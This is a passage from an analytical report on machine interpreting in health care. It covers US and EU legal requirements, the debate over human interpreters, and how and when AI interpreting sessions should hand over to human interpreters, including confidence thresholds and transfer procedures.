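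Audits also depend on what the system stores. If the recogniser in a cascade transcribes a dose incorrectly, an auditor who compares the English transcript with the machine's Spanish translation will find that they match. The auditor needs the original audio to find the mistake, just as a live monitor needs to listen to the nurse as well as read both texts. But keeping recordings creates a confidentiality risk. Lopez Vera points out that many commercial systems send speech to outside servers, often without making clear how long it is kept or what else it is used for. A hospital that wants useful audits has to settle those questions before it records anyone.

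### What American health law requires

The main American rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010), which prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including on the basis of national origin. It applies to virtually every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group. The Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the detailed regulation in 2024. When a patient with limited English needs interpreting, the hospital "must offer a qualified interpreter" (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). The help must be free, accurate and timely.

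A separate clause of the regulation, on translation, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. This suits a discharge letter, but it is less clear how it applies to speech, because eCFR's *Definitions* defines machine translation as automated translation that is "text-based", though "sometimes with an option for audio input or output".

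A cascade seems to fit that definition because it converts speech to text, translates the text, and converts the result back to speech, but a model that goes directly from speech to speech arguably does not. It would be strange for a patient's protection to depend on a technical design that even the buyer may not know. Even if the clause covers a cascade, nobody can review its output before the patient hears it.

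The gap is smaller than it looks, because the duty to offer a qualified interpreter does not depend on the definition of machine translation. A hospital with that duty cannot meet it by offering only a machine, unless the machine counts as a qualified interpreter. The word "human" appears in the clause on reviewing translations but not in the definition of an interpreter, so a vendor might argue that a machine can qualify. But the definition also requires demonstrated proficiency and professional ethics, which are hard to apply to software. Haynes reports that neither federal nor California rules currently recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified medical interpreter, though she found that Opalite's customers already use its product in clinical discussions.

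The regulation does not require patients to accept an interpreter. A patient who would rather have an adult relative interpret must say so in private with a qualified interpreter present, the relative must agree, and the hospital must document both. The regulation has no similar procedure for patients who prefer a machine. A clinic could therefore ask "Is the tablet OK?" in English, record a nod as a refusal of the interpreter, and claim to have followed the rule.

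In its 2024 letter, HHS says that if a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while looking for a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the machine's output as soon as practicable. When a machine translation does not need human review, HHS says that patients should receive a warning that the document may contain errors. The letter is not binding. It does not state that AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related settings, although Haynes cites it as the source for that view. The case for that view rests on the regulation's duty to offer an interpreter.

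Hospitals also have to decide for themselves which conversations are too important for a machine. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer, told Haynes that federal rules clearly require a human in the loop but do not clearly define a "critical" conversation.

These rules survived the legal challenges of 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination. The online regulation still included the interpreter requirement on 20 July 2026.

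### Title VI and the turn to English

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is broader. It forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, and officials long read it as requiring language help. Congress has not changed the statute, but since 2025 the federal government has withdrawn much of the guidance and regulation built on it.

In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access for people with limited English. The Justice Department withdrew its own 2002 guidance the following month, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). In July it sent every federal agency a memorandum, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), which encouraged them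 to work out which services would be better in English only and to use AI where they still needed translation, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). Federal policy thus favours machines partly because they are cheap. The memorandum refers to "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025).

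The Department of Homeland Security dropped its language guidance in July 2026. Quintero Bonilla (2026), in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*, explains that organisations funded by the department have the same legal duties but have lost the document that helped them work out how to comply. The Justice Department went further on 12 November, writing in new guidance that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English" (quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The public can comment until 11 January, according to Williams (2026), in *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*. Guidance to agencies cannot repeal the Section 1557 regulation, so hospitals still have a duty to offer an interpreter.

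A change to the Title VI regulations may matter more for machine interpreting. The regulations used to cover disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. The Justice Department removed those provisions from its own regulations in a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). HHS did the same on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect.

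Suppose a hospital uses one machine for every language. Its Spanish-speaking patients do well, but its Somali-speaking patients hear serious errors every day. The written policy treats everyone alike, so under Title VI HHS would now have to show that the hospital meant to discriminate. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Patients have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, and LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, concludes that they now have effectively no recourse under that law. LeadingAge adds that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations. The Somali-speaking patients could still complain under Section 1557 that the hospital never offered them an interpreter.

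### What the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override or disregard the output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

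By that standard, a nurse who speaks only English would be a poor overseer of a machine speaking Vietnamese, even with a stop button, because she would not know when to press it. The Act does not state that the overseer of an interpreting system must know both languages, though it is hard to see how anyone else could judge when to override it.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, however, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention interpreting, so whether an interpreting system counts depends on what it is for. The list includes AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications. A machine that interprets an asylum interview could reasonably fall under this use, because the official decides the case on the words it produces. The Act can exempt a system that performs only a preparatory task, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example.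 A supplier might claim this exemption for interpreting, but the comparison is weak because an asylum interview is often the main evidence in the case.

The list is less clear about court interpreting. It covers AI that helps judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law", where "interpreting" means working out meaning, not conveying it in another language. A machine that puts a witness's testimony into another language affects the facts before the judge but does not analyse them. An ordinary medical consultation or a conference speech appears to fall outside the list. Interpreting software could also become high-risk as part of a regulated medical device, but a general interpreting app probably would not count as one.

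The original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a public body that is now buying a system needs to check which date applies to its contract. The date matters little to most clinics, because Article 14 probably does not cover their use of machine interpreting.

### Should only humans interpret?

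Lopez Vera argues for keeping human interpreters as the standard. She imagines a patient who uses an idiom to describe tightness in the chest. The machine translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the doctor decides it can wait. A professional interpreter would have asked what the patient meant. She worries more that once hospitals routinely accept this kind of service, people who do not speak English will receive a lower standard of care than everyone else, and that speakers of Indigenous and other less-resourced languages will fare worst.

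Accountability is another reason for caution. An interpreter has a professional duty of confidentiality and can explain a choice of words afterwards. When a machine makes a mistake, the clinician, the hospital or the developer could be held responsible, and Kokorelias and colleagues consider the question unresolved. They would require a professional interpreter for consent discussions, complex diagnoses and emotionally sensitive conversations.

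Patients often get no interpreter at all. Kokorelias and colleagues acknowledge that cost, scheduling and staff shortages make it hard to get interpreters reliably, and that families sometimes rely on children instead. They also cite a review in which patients often found even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worried about errors. Patients' reassurance is not evidence of accuracy, since a mistranslation may well reassure them too. But if a woman is in labour and no available interpreter speaks her language, comparing the machine with a certified interpreter is irrelevant.

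Lopez Vera explicitly sets aside whether AI can be better than no interpreter. She opposes routinely replacing interpreters with machines but accepts that machines may help when no professional is available. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and much of the remaining dispute is over what "available" means. If a hospital may use the machine only after its own staff and outside suppliers have failed to find an interpreter, human interpreting largely remains the standard. If a five-minute wait is enough, as three-quarters of the managers in Boostlingo's survey seemed willing to consider for routine conversations, the exception could soon become normal practice.

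American rules already contain a possible compromise. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, a hospital may rely on an unqualified adult while it looks for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or supplement what the first person conveyed. HHS applies similar reasoning to machines in its paramedic example. Hospitals could treat machine interpreting the same way whenever they can't find an interpreter, and have a qualified interpreter review the important points with the patient later. They would have to keep looking for an interpreter after the machine started interpreting, even though the search would then seem less urgent.

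## When a machine should hand over

A standby interpreter can help only after something brings them into the conversation. This can be a rule about the type of conversation, a request from one of the speakers, a professional's judgment during the session, or a signal from the software. Each trigger catches different problems and leaves a different person to act. A handover also takes time and costs money, so it matters when one is worthwhile.

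### When a handover is worth its cost

A simple rule describes the choice. Hand over when

(p − q) × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine will make a serious error in the rest of the conversation, q is the chance that the interpreter will, L is the harm such an error would do, and c is the cost of the handover, including the delay. L and c must be in the same units, which could be dollars or points on a scale that the hospital has drawn up.

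Suppose a hospital puts the harm from a serious error about a new medicine at 100 points and the burden of a handover at 5. If the chance of such an error is 10% for the machine (p) and 2% for the interpreter (q), a handover prevents 8 points of expected harm, so it is worth making. For an appointment reminder, where an error does 20 points of harm, it prevents only 1.6, so the machine can carry on. The decision also depends on how well the machine handles the patient's language. If the machine is poor in that language and p is 40%, a handover is worth making even for the reminder, because it prevents 7.6 points.

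Feinberg and colleagues measured error rates of 33.3% of passages for Google Translate and 4.8% for interpreters. With these as rough values, the rule favours an interpreter when the harm from an error is more than about three and a half times the cost of a handover. The multiple is about seven for Spanish and two for Swahili, though the figures for single languages are shaky. A hospital pays for a handover only once per conversation, so a conversation longer than the study's half-minute passages would justify a handover for less serious harm.

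Sometimes p may be lower than q, since two of the systems in Ding's study outperformed most interpreters on prepared speech, even those with speech recognition on screen. Her scores combine major and minor errors, so they do not establish whether the systems or the interpreters would make fewer serious errors. But they show that q should describe the interpreter who will actually take the call, not an ideal one.

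The rule also assumes that an error does the same harm whether the machine or the interpreter makes it. A machine's fluent mistakes may do more harm, so a hospital can use a separate value of L for each.

### Screening before the session

Screening sorts conversations by type before they start, so a machine handles a scheduling call and a human interpreter handles a conversation about a cancer diagnosis. This can prevent errors that nobody in the room would have noticed.

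Much of the American advice on screening comes from the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024). People from across the interpreting industry, including staff of professional bodies and of the vendor Boostlingo, set it up in 2023. The research company CSA Research surveyed 2,543 people for the task force in ten languages. Two-thirds were interpreters, whose work is at stake, and only 11% of all respondents had used or tested automated interpreting more than slightly. The results therefore show what people in the field would accept, but are poor evidence of what machines can do.

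Among 243 people who use interpreters, 54% thought automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations and 16% for high-risk ones. Urgency made less difference, with 40% finding it suitable for non-urgent conversations and 26% for urgent ones. Organisations that request or provide interpreting were most favourable towards using it for notifications (60%) and scheduling (57%). Respondents were divided on whether a machine is better than no interpreter. The task force's slides from May 2024 show 44% agreeing, while its October slides give only the 8% who agreed strongly.

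The October slides, in the SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), also contain a decision model:

1. If the situation is not low-risk, use a human interpreter.
2. If it is low-risk and the content is simple, use AI interpreting.
3. If it is low-risk but the content is complex, ask whether the AI can handle it. If so, use AI with human oversight. If not, use a human interpreter.

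For simple, low-risk conversations, the flowchart beside this text instead shows AI with human oversight. A clinic can leave its scheduling calls unsupervised under the text, but has to find someone to oversee them under the flowchart. The model also includes a check of the AI's capability only for complex content. A call telling a Burmese-speaking patient when to come in would therefore go straight to the machine, although Burmese was Google Translate's worst language in Feinberg and colleagues' test. The model would be safer if language were its first criterion.

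In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and CoSET, a partner organisation for sign language users, released Part A of a toolkit for organisations considering AI interpreting. Its five checklists cover the organisation's readiness, the setting, risk, vendors and procurement. The risk checklist gives examples of risk factors and asks the organisation to rate each use on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk". Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, an article from a language-industry news company, points out that the toolkit does not define low-risk or high-risk scenarios, or low or high complexity.

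The toolkit leaves these definitions out so that organisations can assess risk in their own context. Hospitals do differ, but without fixed thresholds two clinics could rate the same consultation differently and both claim to have followed the toolkit. A clinic that wants to save money could also find reasons for a lower rating. An Australian government form for AI projects in general, *3. Threshold assessment*, is stricter. Users still judge how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but a table then determines the overall rating. For example, a "possible" harm with "major" consequences is always high-risk.

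Jeff Shaul, a software developer who co-wrote the toolkit, seems to have doubts about a single scale. In Localization Today's podcast *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), he called it flawed to treat risk as a line from low to high. He would look separately at whether the technology works, what the person relying on it needs, and where the conversation takes place. Ordering in a restaurant, for example, can become dangerous if the customer has a peanut allergy. MasterWord's *How to Evaluate AI Solutions for Meaningful Language Access* (2025), a worksheet from an interpreting company whose chief executive co-founded the task force, takes a similar approach. It rates each aspect of a use as suitable, borderline or unsuitable. A single borderline rating is enough to suggest human oversight, so a quiet room cannot make up for a language the machine handles badly.

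More exact standards may come in the rest of the toolkit. The task force planned to set baseline expectations for models and performance measures in Part B, and to cover the law in Part C. Shaul said on the podcast that Part B would come out "in the fall". The episode is dated March 2026, but he probably meant fall 2025, since the speakers say Part A came out the month they were speaking. Neither part appears to have come out by early December 2026.

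Even a precise screening rule can only cover the conversation staff expect. NoBarrier AI acknowledges that its product carries a different risk when confirming an appointment than when explaining consent to surgery. But a patient who calls to change an appointment may mention chest pain, and the call is then in the wrong category. Screening puts the burden on the managers who define the categories and on the receptionist who must choose one, perhaps before she can ask the patient what the visit is about.

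### A request from either speaker

A patient or clinician who is unhappy with the machine can ask for a person. *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (Roat, 2024) lists questions that a hospital should answer before it buys such a system. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American non-profit, ratified the list. A hospital should ask how patients and clinicians can accept or decline AI interpreting each time staff use it, with a qualified interpreter as the alternative. It should also have a protocol for switching mid-session, and decide how to document the use of AI and track errors.

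Roat's other questions are for the vendor. How does the AI monitor its own output? How will it detect that a listener has not understood? How will the system record and tell others that a clinician had to switch to an interpreter because the AI's responses were inadequate? Roat does not specify acceptable answers, so the list can expose gaps but does not set a minimum standard.

In the SAFE-AI Task Force survey, 89% of 250 people who use interpreters wanted to know whether a person or a machine was interpreting. Among organisations that request or provide interpreting, only 25% said quick access to a person would make automated systems a lot more helpful, and another 27% said it would make them a little more helpful.

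A right to request a human gives little protection against errors that sound normal, such as the heavy head that became a swollen one. *AskQE* (2025), a paper on automatic checks for translation, explains that people who know only the source language often also lack the subject knowledge they would need to judge the output.

Back-translation, which turns the output back into the speaker's language, can give them a clue. A doctor who read the garbled headache instruction would probably stop. But the second translation can add its own mistake, or hide the first one if the software happens to guess what the doctor meant. Reading every sentence twice would also slow the consultation.

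The right to ask for a human interpreter is more useful when the patient's reason is something other than accuracy. A woman who is about to describe violence at home may prefer to tell a person, and can ask to do so without first finding a mistake. But if she asks in Somali and the machine mistranslates her, the right is useless to her, so the screen needs a button that works without translation and a recorded explanation that a qualified interpreter has approved. Staff should also offer an interpreter again when the subject becomes more serious. Otherwise a patient who wants one has to object to a choice the staff have already made, and may fear a longer wait.

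Patients can use their right to choose a human interpreter, but they cannot use it to check whether the machine is accurate. A hospital that treats a lack of requests for a human as evidence of good interpreting is relying on patients to notice errors, and they are the people least able to do so.

### The professional's judgment

A nurse who speaks no Vietnamese can still notice a long silence, an answer that doesn't fit the question, or a patient who keeps turning to his daughter for help. She can also recognise conditions in which machines tend to perform poorly. The SAFE-AI Task Force lists background noise, several people speaking, strong accents, children's speech, trauma and the effects of a stroke. A hospital can treat any of these conditions as sufficient reason for a handover, so that the nurse doesn't have to wait for an error.

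A professional interpreter can also tell when a conversation is beyond what the machine can handle. On the Localization Today podcast, Ludmila Golovine of MasterWord described an emergency call in which the software filters out the sound of violence as background noise. The team on its way needs to know about the violence, so the machine could translate every word correctly and still leave out the most important information in the call.

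Roat notes that qualified interpreters watch for signs that a listener has not understood. When a machine interprets, the clinician has to watch for these signs while also making a diagnosis, and may well miss them. Asking the patient to explain the plan in their own words can help. If the clinician said fifteen milligrams and the machine translated it as fifty, the patient will probably say fifty, and the clinician will hear the wrong number. The check fails if the machine makes matching mistakes in both directions, for instance by confusing the same two medical terms each time.

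A handover immediately delays a clinician who has other patients waiting, while the harm from an error falls on the patient and often comes later. Clinicians may therefore hand over too late even when they mean well. A written list of situations that always require an interpreter would help, because clinicians would no longer have to justify the delay each time.

### Automatic signals from speech recognition

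Software can also score each utterance and raise an alarm when the score is too low. Engineers call this selective prediction. The system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or defers to something better, such as a human expert. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea to work from 1957.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the machine keeps and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. If a machine keeps 80 of 100 utterances and gets 4 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk, counting each error as a loss of 1, is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score is good at separating errors from correct output.

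The speech recogniser's confidence is the easiest score to obtain. A recogniser writes its transcript in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Suppose "fifty" scores 3, "fifteen" scores 2 and all other tokens score low enough to ignore. The recogniser's confidence in "fifty" is its probability, e³ ÷ (e³ + e²), or 73%.

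In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested an English version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on 400 sentences with artificial noise at 29 levels. In heavy noise, between 10% and 20% of tokens were wrong even though Whisper's confidence in them was at least 70%. Confidence was a weak guide in mild noise too, since a threshold that let through a quarter of the wrong tokens also rejected about a quarter of the right ones.

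They then trained a second program to find tokens with too much confidence and divide their raw scores by a number greater than one. Dividing by two would lower "fifty" from 73% to 62%, enough to set off an alarm with a threshold of 70%, but the word in the transcript would not change. In heavy noise, the second program cut the share of tokens that were wrong but confident from 11.1% to 6.6%. It did little to separate right tokens from wrong ones, since the error rate at which the two kinds of mistake are equally common fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. The noise in that part of the test was louder than the speaker, which is worse than in most clinics.

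Recognition confidence cannot catch mistranslations, and the translation model's own probabilities may not help much either. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to pick out written translations that needed a better model, and the results were about as good as picking at random.

### Scoring the translation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a correct version for comparison. Most estimators compare a transcript with its translation, so they miss recognition errors, just as an auditor without the recording would. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, found that a leading text estimator agreed less well with human judges when it used automatic transcripts instead of careful human ones.

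Newer estimators use audio of the original speech. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, built one that scores a written translation against the audio. They trained it on human ratings, scores from existing estimators and translations that they had damaged on purpose. Most of that damage was heavy, such as replacing about half the words, and so unfortunately unlike a small error such as a wrong dose. They favoured heavy damage because changing one or two words might reverse the meaning or hardly matter, which made it hard to assign a fair score.

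The test of HydraQE measured how well its scores matched human ratings of competing translations of the same speech, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that the scores and the human ratings rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. HydraQE's best average for English into German and Chinese was about 0.30. If there were no ties, it would have picked the translation that people preferred in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much better at ranking whole translation systems, which helps a buyer choose a product but doesn't help a patient in the middle of a consultation.

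Züfle and colleagues got a better result on recordings of conference talks by training a speech language model on human ratings. Its tau was about 0.50 with the audio and a human transcript, and about 0.45 with an automatic transcript. However, when only the speaker's intonation could decide between two translations, the model scored the right one higher in at most about 20% of pairs, counting ties as failures. It would therefore be a poor guide to whether a translation had kept the nurse's stress on "with". Both studies scored written translations, so they do not cover faults in the artificial voice either.

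An alarm needs to detect serious errors, and average quality may not predict them well. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested how well language models could tell whether a written English–German translation contained a major error. They scored the models by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Several models scored above 0.90 on a collection made largely by planting errors in good translations, but the best score on an older collection with subtler errors was 0.51, from a model the researchers had trained for the task.

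*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, cites a similar best score of 0.55 from a 2021 competition on critical errors. It also cites a test in which a strong quality estimator missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites. Some of the models Chopra and colleagues used, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better. A hospital should still ask whether a vendor tested its alarm on planted errors or on errors the product itself had made.

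Some results for written text are much better. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a language model to score English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. The model had a 97% chance of rating a passage with a major error as riskier than one without. Unlike in live interpreting, the scoring did not have to happen in real time.

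Predicting difficulty from the original alone would suit live speech better, because the warning could come before the patient hears anything. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tests models that do this for text. But in the Pali study, error detection got slightly worse when a measure of how unusual each passage was was added. A difficulty estimate can show where a translation is likely to fail, but not whether a particular translation has failed, which an alarm must detect.

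### Disagreement and repetition

Another way to detect errors is to run two translation systems and raise an alarm when their results differ in meaning. If one produces "fifteen" and the other "fifty", someone should ask which number was meant. The method fails when both systems make the same mistake. Four of Ding's five systems mistranslated "march", so a pair picked at random would have had a 60% chance of sharing the error. Systems from different vendors may also share a translation engine, as UD Talk and Google Translate seem to.

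Developers can also ask one model for several versions of an output and compare them. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) tested this on software that turns plain instructions into commands for computer networks. The amount of disagreement was good for ranking results by risk but poor as an absolute measure, because it could not reveal mistakes that the model made every time. A related signal showed whether the uncertainty was about a value, which the operator could supply, or about the command itself, in which case the operator had to rephrase the request. Interpreting software could similarly ask a doctor to repeat only the dose when that is the uncertain part.

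Counting repeated requests for clarification is simpler still. If a patient says "What?" twice, or a doctor asks the same question three times, the software can call an interpreter. This detects breakdowns that the speakers have noticed but may be too polite or too busy to act on. It will also call an interpreter needlessly when the patient is hard of hearing, and it will miss misunderstandings that neither speaker notices.

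### Choosing a threshold

It is hard to set the quality score below which a machine should hand over. Farinhas and colleagues avoided the problem by translating a whole batch of texts with a small model, ranking the results by estimated quality and sending the worst to a larger model. Human raters found the combined output about as good as the larger model's alone when the larger model handled only 30% to 50% of the texts. This method cannot be used in a live conversation, because nobody knows whether a sentence will be among the worst 30% until the conversation is over. A live system needs a fixed threshold or one that adjusts as the conversation proceeds.

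The larger model did better than the smaller one on only 43% of individual texts, so a poor score does not guarantee that deferring will help. *RouteLMT* (2026) therefore estimates how much a second model would improve a translation, which is closer to p − q than an estimate of quality alone is. The systems in both papers pass work to another model, but handing over to an interpreter costs far more.

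A single confidence threshold may also protect some patients better than others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed set of responses in many languages. When one model kept only the half of the requests it was most confident about, it made no errors in English but got up to 9% wrong in another language. These were typed decisions, not translations, but an interpreting product with one setting for every language could have the same problem. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), which filters written translations, sets a separate threshold for each language and direction, and hospitals could ask vendors to do the same.

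A stricter threshold also stops more output that was fine. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this "lost value" and counts the correct answers a model withheld. In interpreting, false alarms would probably outnumber real ones, because most utterances contain no serious error.

Suppose a machine interprets 1,000 utterances and makes serious errors in 20. An alarm that detects 80% of the errors will catch 16 and miss 4. If it also goes off for 10% of the other 980 utterances, it will produce 98 false alarms. The table compares this setting with a less sensitive one that detects half the errors and goes off falsely for 1% of the rest. All the figures are invented.

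| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 16 | 10 |
| Serious errors missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | about 50% |

The sensitive alarm does carry information, since the chance of a serious error is 2% for an average utterance, 14% after an alarm and about 0.5% without one. But in a consultation of 100 utterances, the alarm will go off about eleven times, first at around the ninth utterance on average. A hospital that called an interpreter at every alarm would hand over almost all its consultations, usually because of a false alarm, and might as well start with the interpreter.

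The sensitive setting catches six more errors but raises 88 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile if the response is to ask the doctor to repeat a dose, which takes a few seconds, but not if each alarm means a long wait for an interpreter during a call about parking. The software could therefore ask for a repetition first and call an interpreter if the second attempt also scores badly. If the subject is serious enough, it could call one immediately.

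Neither response helps with the four errors that set off no alarm. If one of them involves a dose, staff who trust the alarm may be less inclined to check the dose. Hospitals can reduce that risk by having a qualified interpreter confirm every dose, whatever the software's score.

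## How a session passes to a human interpreter

Hospitals were passing calls between sources of interpreting long before any of those sources was a machine. In call centres, rollover is a routing rule that sends a session to the next available source when the first fails or does not answer. In slides prepared for Hawaii, Puglisi (2013) described the routing order on the Health Care Interpreter Network, a group of American hospitals that share their staff interpreters by phone and video. A hospital's own interpreters took the languages in most demand, interpreters at other member hospitals took the next tier, and contractors took everything else. In 2006, when three Californian public hospitals ran the network, Cisco reported that it carried about 3,000 calls a month, of which interpreters at those hospitals answered 1,200. The rest presumably went to outside suppliers.

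Rollover of this kind works, but it gets expensive when demand rises. At a webinar of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (2020), Cambridge Health Alliance, a Massachusetts hospital group, described the call centre it opened in 2008. By 2012 its own interpreters handled more than 80% of calls in its major languages. When clinics closed to in-person visits in spring 2020, requests rose from about 1,300 a day to 1,600. Over that financial year the share of calls its own staff answered fell by 8%, and spending on outside vendors rose by 29%. Prysock and Arce (2020), in *Temporary Transition to Remote Interpreting During Health Emergencies*, called a rollover function behind staff interpreters "vital" for a hospital call centre.

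A session can also switch from one medium to another. If video fails, LanguageLine (2026) offers its British customers interpreting by telephone, which covers about 240 languages, compared with 50 by video. This doesn't help a deaf patient who uses British Sign Language, though for a Polish speaker it is only an inconvenience.

In these older arrangements, a call was usually transferred before any interpreting had begun. But a machine may have been interpreting for several minutes before a person takes over, and that person has to continue the conversation without knowing how much of it the patient understood correctly.

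### The steps of a handover

Suppose a machine has been interpreting for six minutes between a nurse and a Vietnamese-speaking patient who is starting a new medicine, and the nurse decides she wants a human interpreter.

1. She triggers the handover. In Boostlingo's product she clicks a banner, enters feedback in a pop-up window and confirms, according to Brockman, in *AI Interpreter User Guide*. The company's sales material describes the same thing as one tap.
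2. The platform looks for an interpreter. Boostlingo's searches with the language and type of service that the nurse chose at the start. AMN Healthcare's *When Seconds Count* (2026), from a large American supplier of human medical interpreters, adds that a hospital can have calls go first to interpreters with a particular credential, such as state registration.
3. The nurse and the patient wait.
4. The interpreter joins, either in the same call or in a new one.
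5. The nurse briefs the interpreter. Prysock suggests that remote interpreters open by asking whether this is the emergency room and who is at the bedside. After a machine session, the interpreter also needs to know why the nurse wanted a person.
6. The interpreter, the nurse and the patient check what the machine has already told each side.
7. Someone records the switch.

Copying the language setting from the AI session saves time, but if the AI interpreted poorly because someone had chosen Mandarin for a Cantonese speaker, the human interpreter will also be a Mandarin interpreter. According to Brockman's guide, the AI session ends before the search for a person begins, so the nurse and the patient have no interpreting while they wait, and the nurse cannot explain the delay. It would be better to keep the AI connected until the interpreter has joined, if only to tell the patient that someone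 is coming.

The record of a handover is easy to neglect. Boostlingo marks the machine's call as "Rollover" in the customer's log, so a hospital can count its handovers. To learn from them, the hospital would also need to know why each one happened, when the nurse asked for an interpreter, when the interpreter joined, and which statements turned out to be wrong. LanguageLine's British service for human interpreting keeps only the date, time, duration, language, device and interpreter number. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody could tell from such a log that a patient had heard the wrong dose before the interpreter joined.

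A call can also be lost at any step. *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Prototype Regional Disaster Teleconsultation System* describes a telemedicine pilot, with no interpreting involved, in which clinicians at four hospitals tried to reach a distant expert by video. Of 50 test calls, 23 reached the routing centre, experts responded to 21, 15 connected and only 11 had working video. The median time to connect was 1.6 minutes, but most calls did not connect. Interpreting platforms are older and presumably more reliable than this prototype, but a buyer should still ask how many calls reach each step.

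### What the interpreter inherits

Cold transfers, in which the interpreter arrives knowing nothing of the conversation, seem to be the norm. Heldenberg writes in *Human Escalation* (updated 2 December 2026) that on most platforms the AI session ends completely, and the patient and clinician start again with no history carried over. He sells a competing product, but Brockman's guide largely supports his account. The only information it describes passing to the interpreter's call is the language and service settings and what staff entered before the AI session started.

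The interpreter could instead receive a transcript or a summary, as human agents in ordinary call centres already do. When an AI agent transfers a call, Cisco's software shows the human agent a summary of why the customer called, why the call was transferred and what has happened so far. Boostlingo's *AI Interpreter* lists transcription and summaries among the product's features, and TTG Translates offers a full transcript of each call. Neither company describes giving these records to the interpreter who takes over. Alternatively, the interpreter could listen from the start of the session.

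| | Cold transfer | Transfer with transcript or summary | Interpreter already listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interpreter knows on joining | The language and perhaps the department | What the machine wrote down | What both people said |
| Can they find words the machine misheard? | Only if the speakers repeat them | Rarely | Yes |
| Can they find mistranslations? | Only if the speakers repeat them | Yes, if the transcript has both languages | Yes |
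| Delay | The wait, then repetition | The wait, then reading | Almost none |
| Interpreters needed | Enough for the sessions handed over | Enough for the sessions handed over | Enough for every session |

Giving the interpreter a transcript, rather than transferring the call cold, can pass on the machine's mistakes. If the recogniser turned the nurse's "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", the English and Vietnamese columns will agree, and the interpreter, who did not hear the nurse say it, will see nothing wrong. Fantinuoli observes that current systems do not flag mishearings, so nothing will mark the number as doubtful. If the nurse now says, "Take it the way I explained," the interpreter has no reason to stop her, and the patient goes home with the wrong dose. The patient will also trust that dose more, because a professional joined the call and raised no objection.

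Mistranslations are easier to find because the nurse's correct English appears next to the wrong Vietnamese. How much a transcript helps therefore depends on where the machine's errors start, which varied with the type of speech in Ding's tests. The interpreter also needs time to read the transcript. Six minutes of consecutive interpreting might contain 400 words of original speech and 400 words of translation, which would take about three minutes to read while the patient waits.

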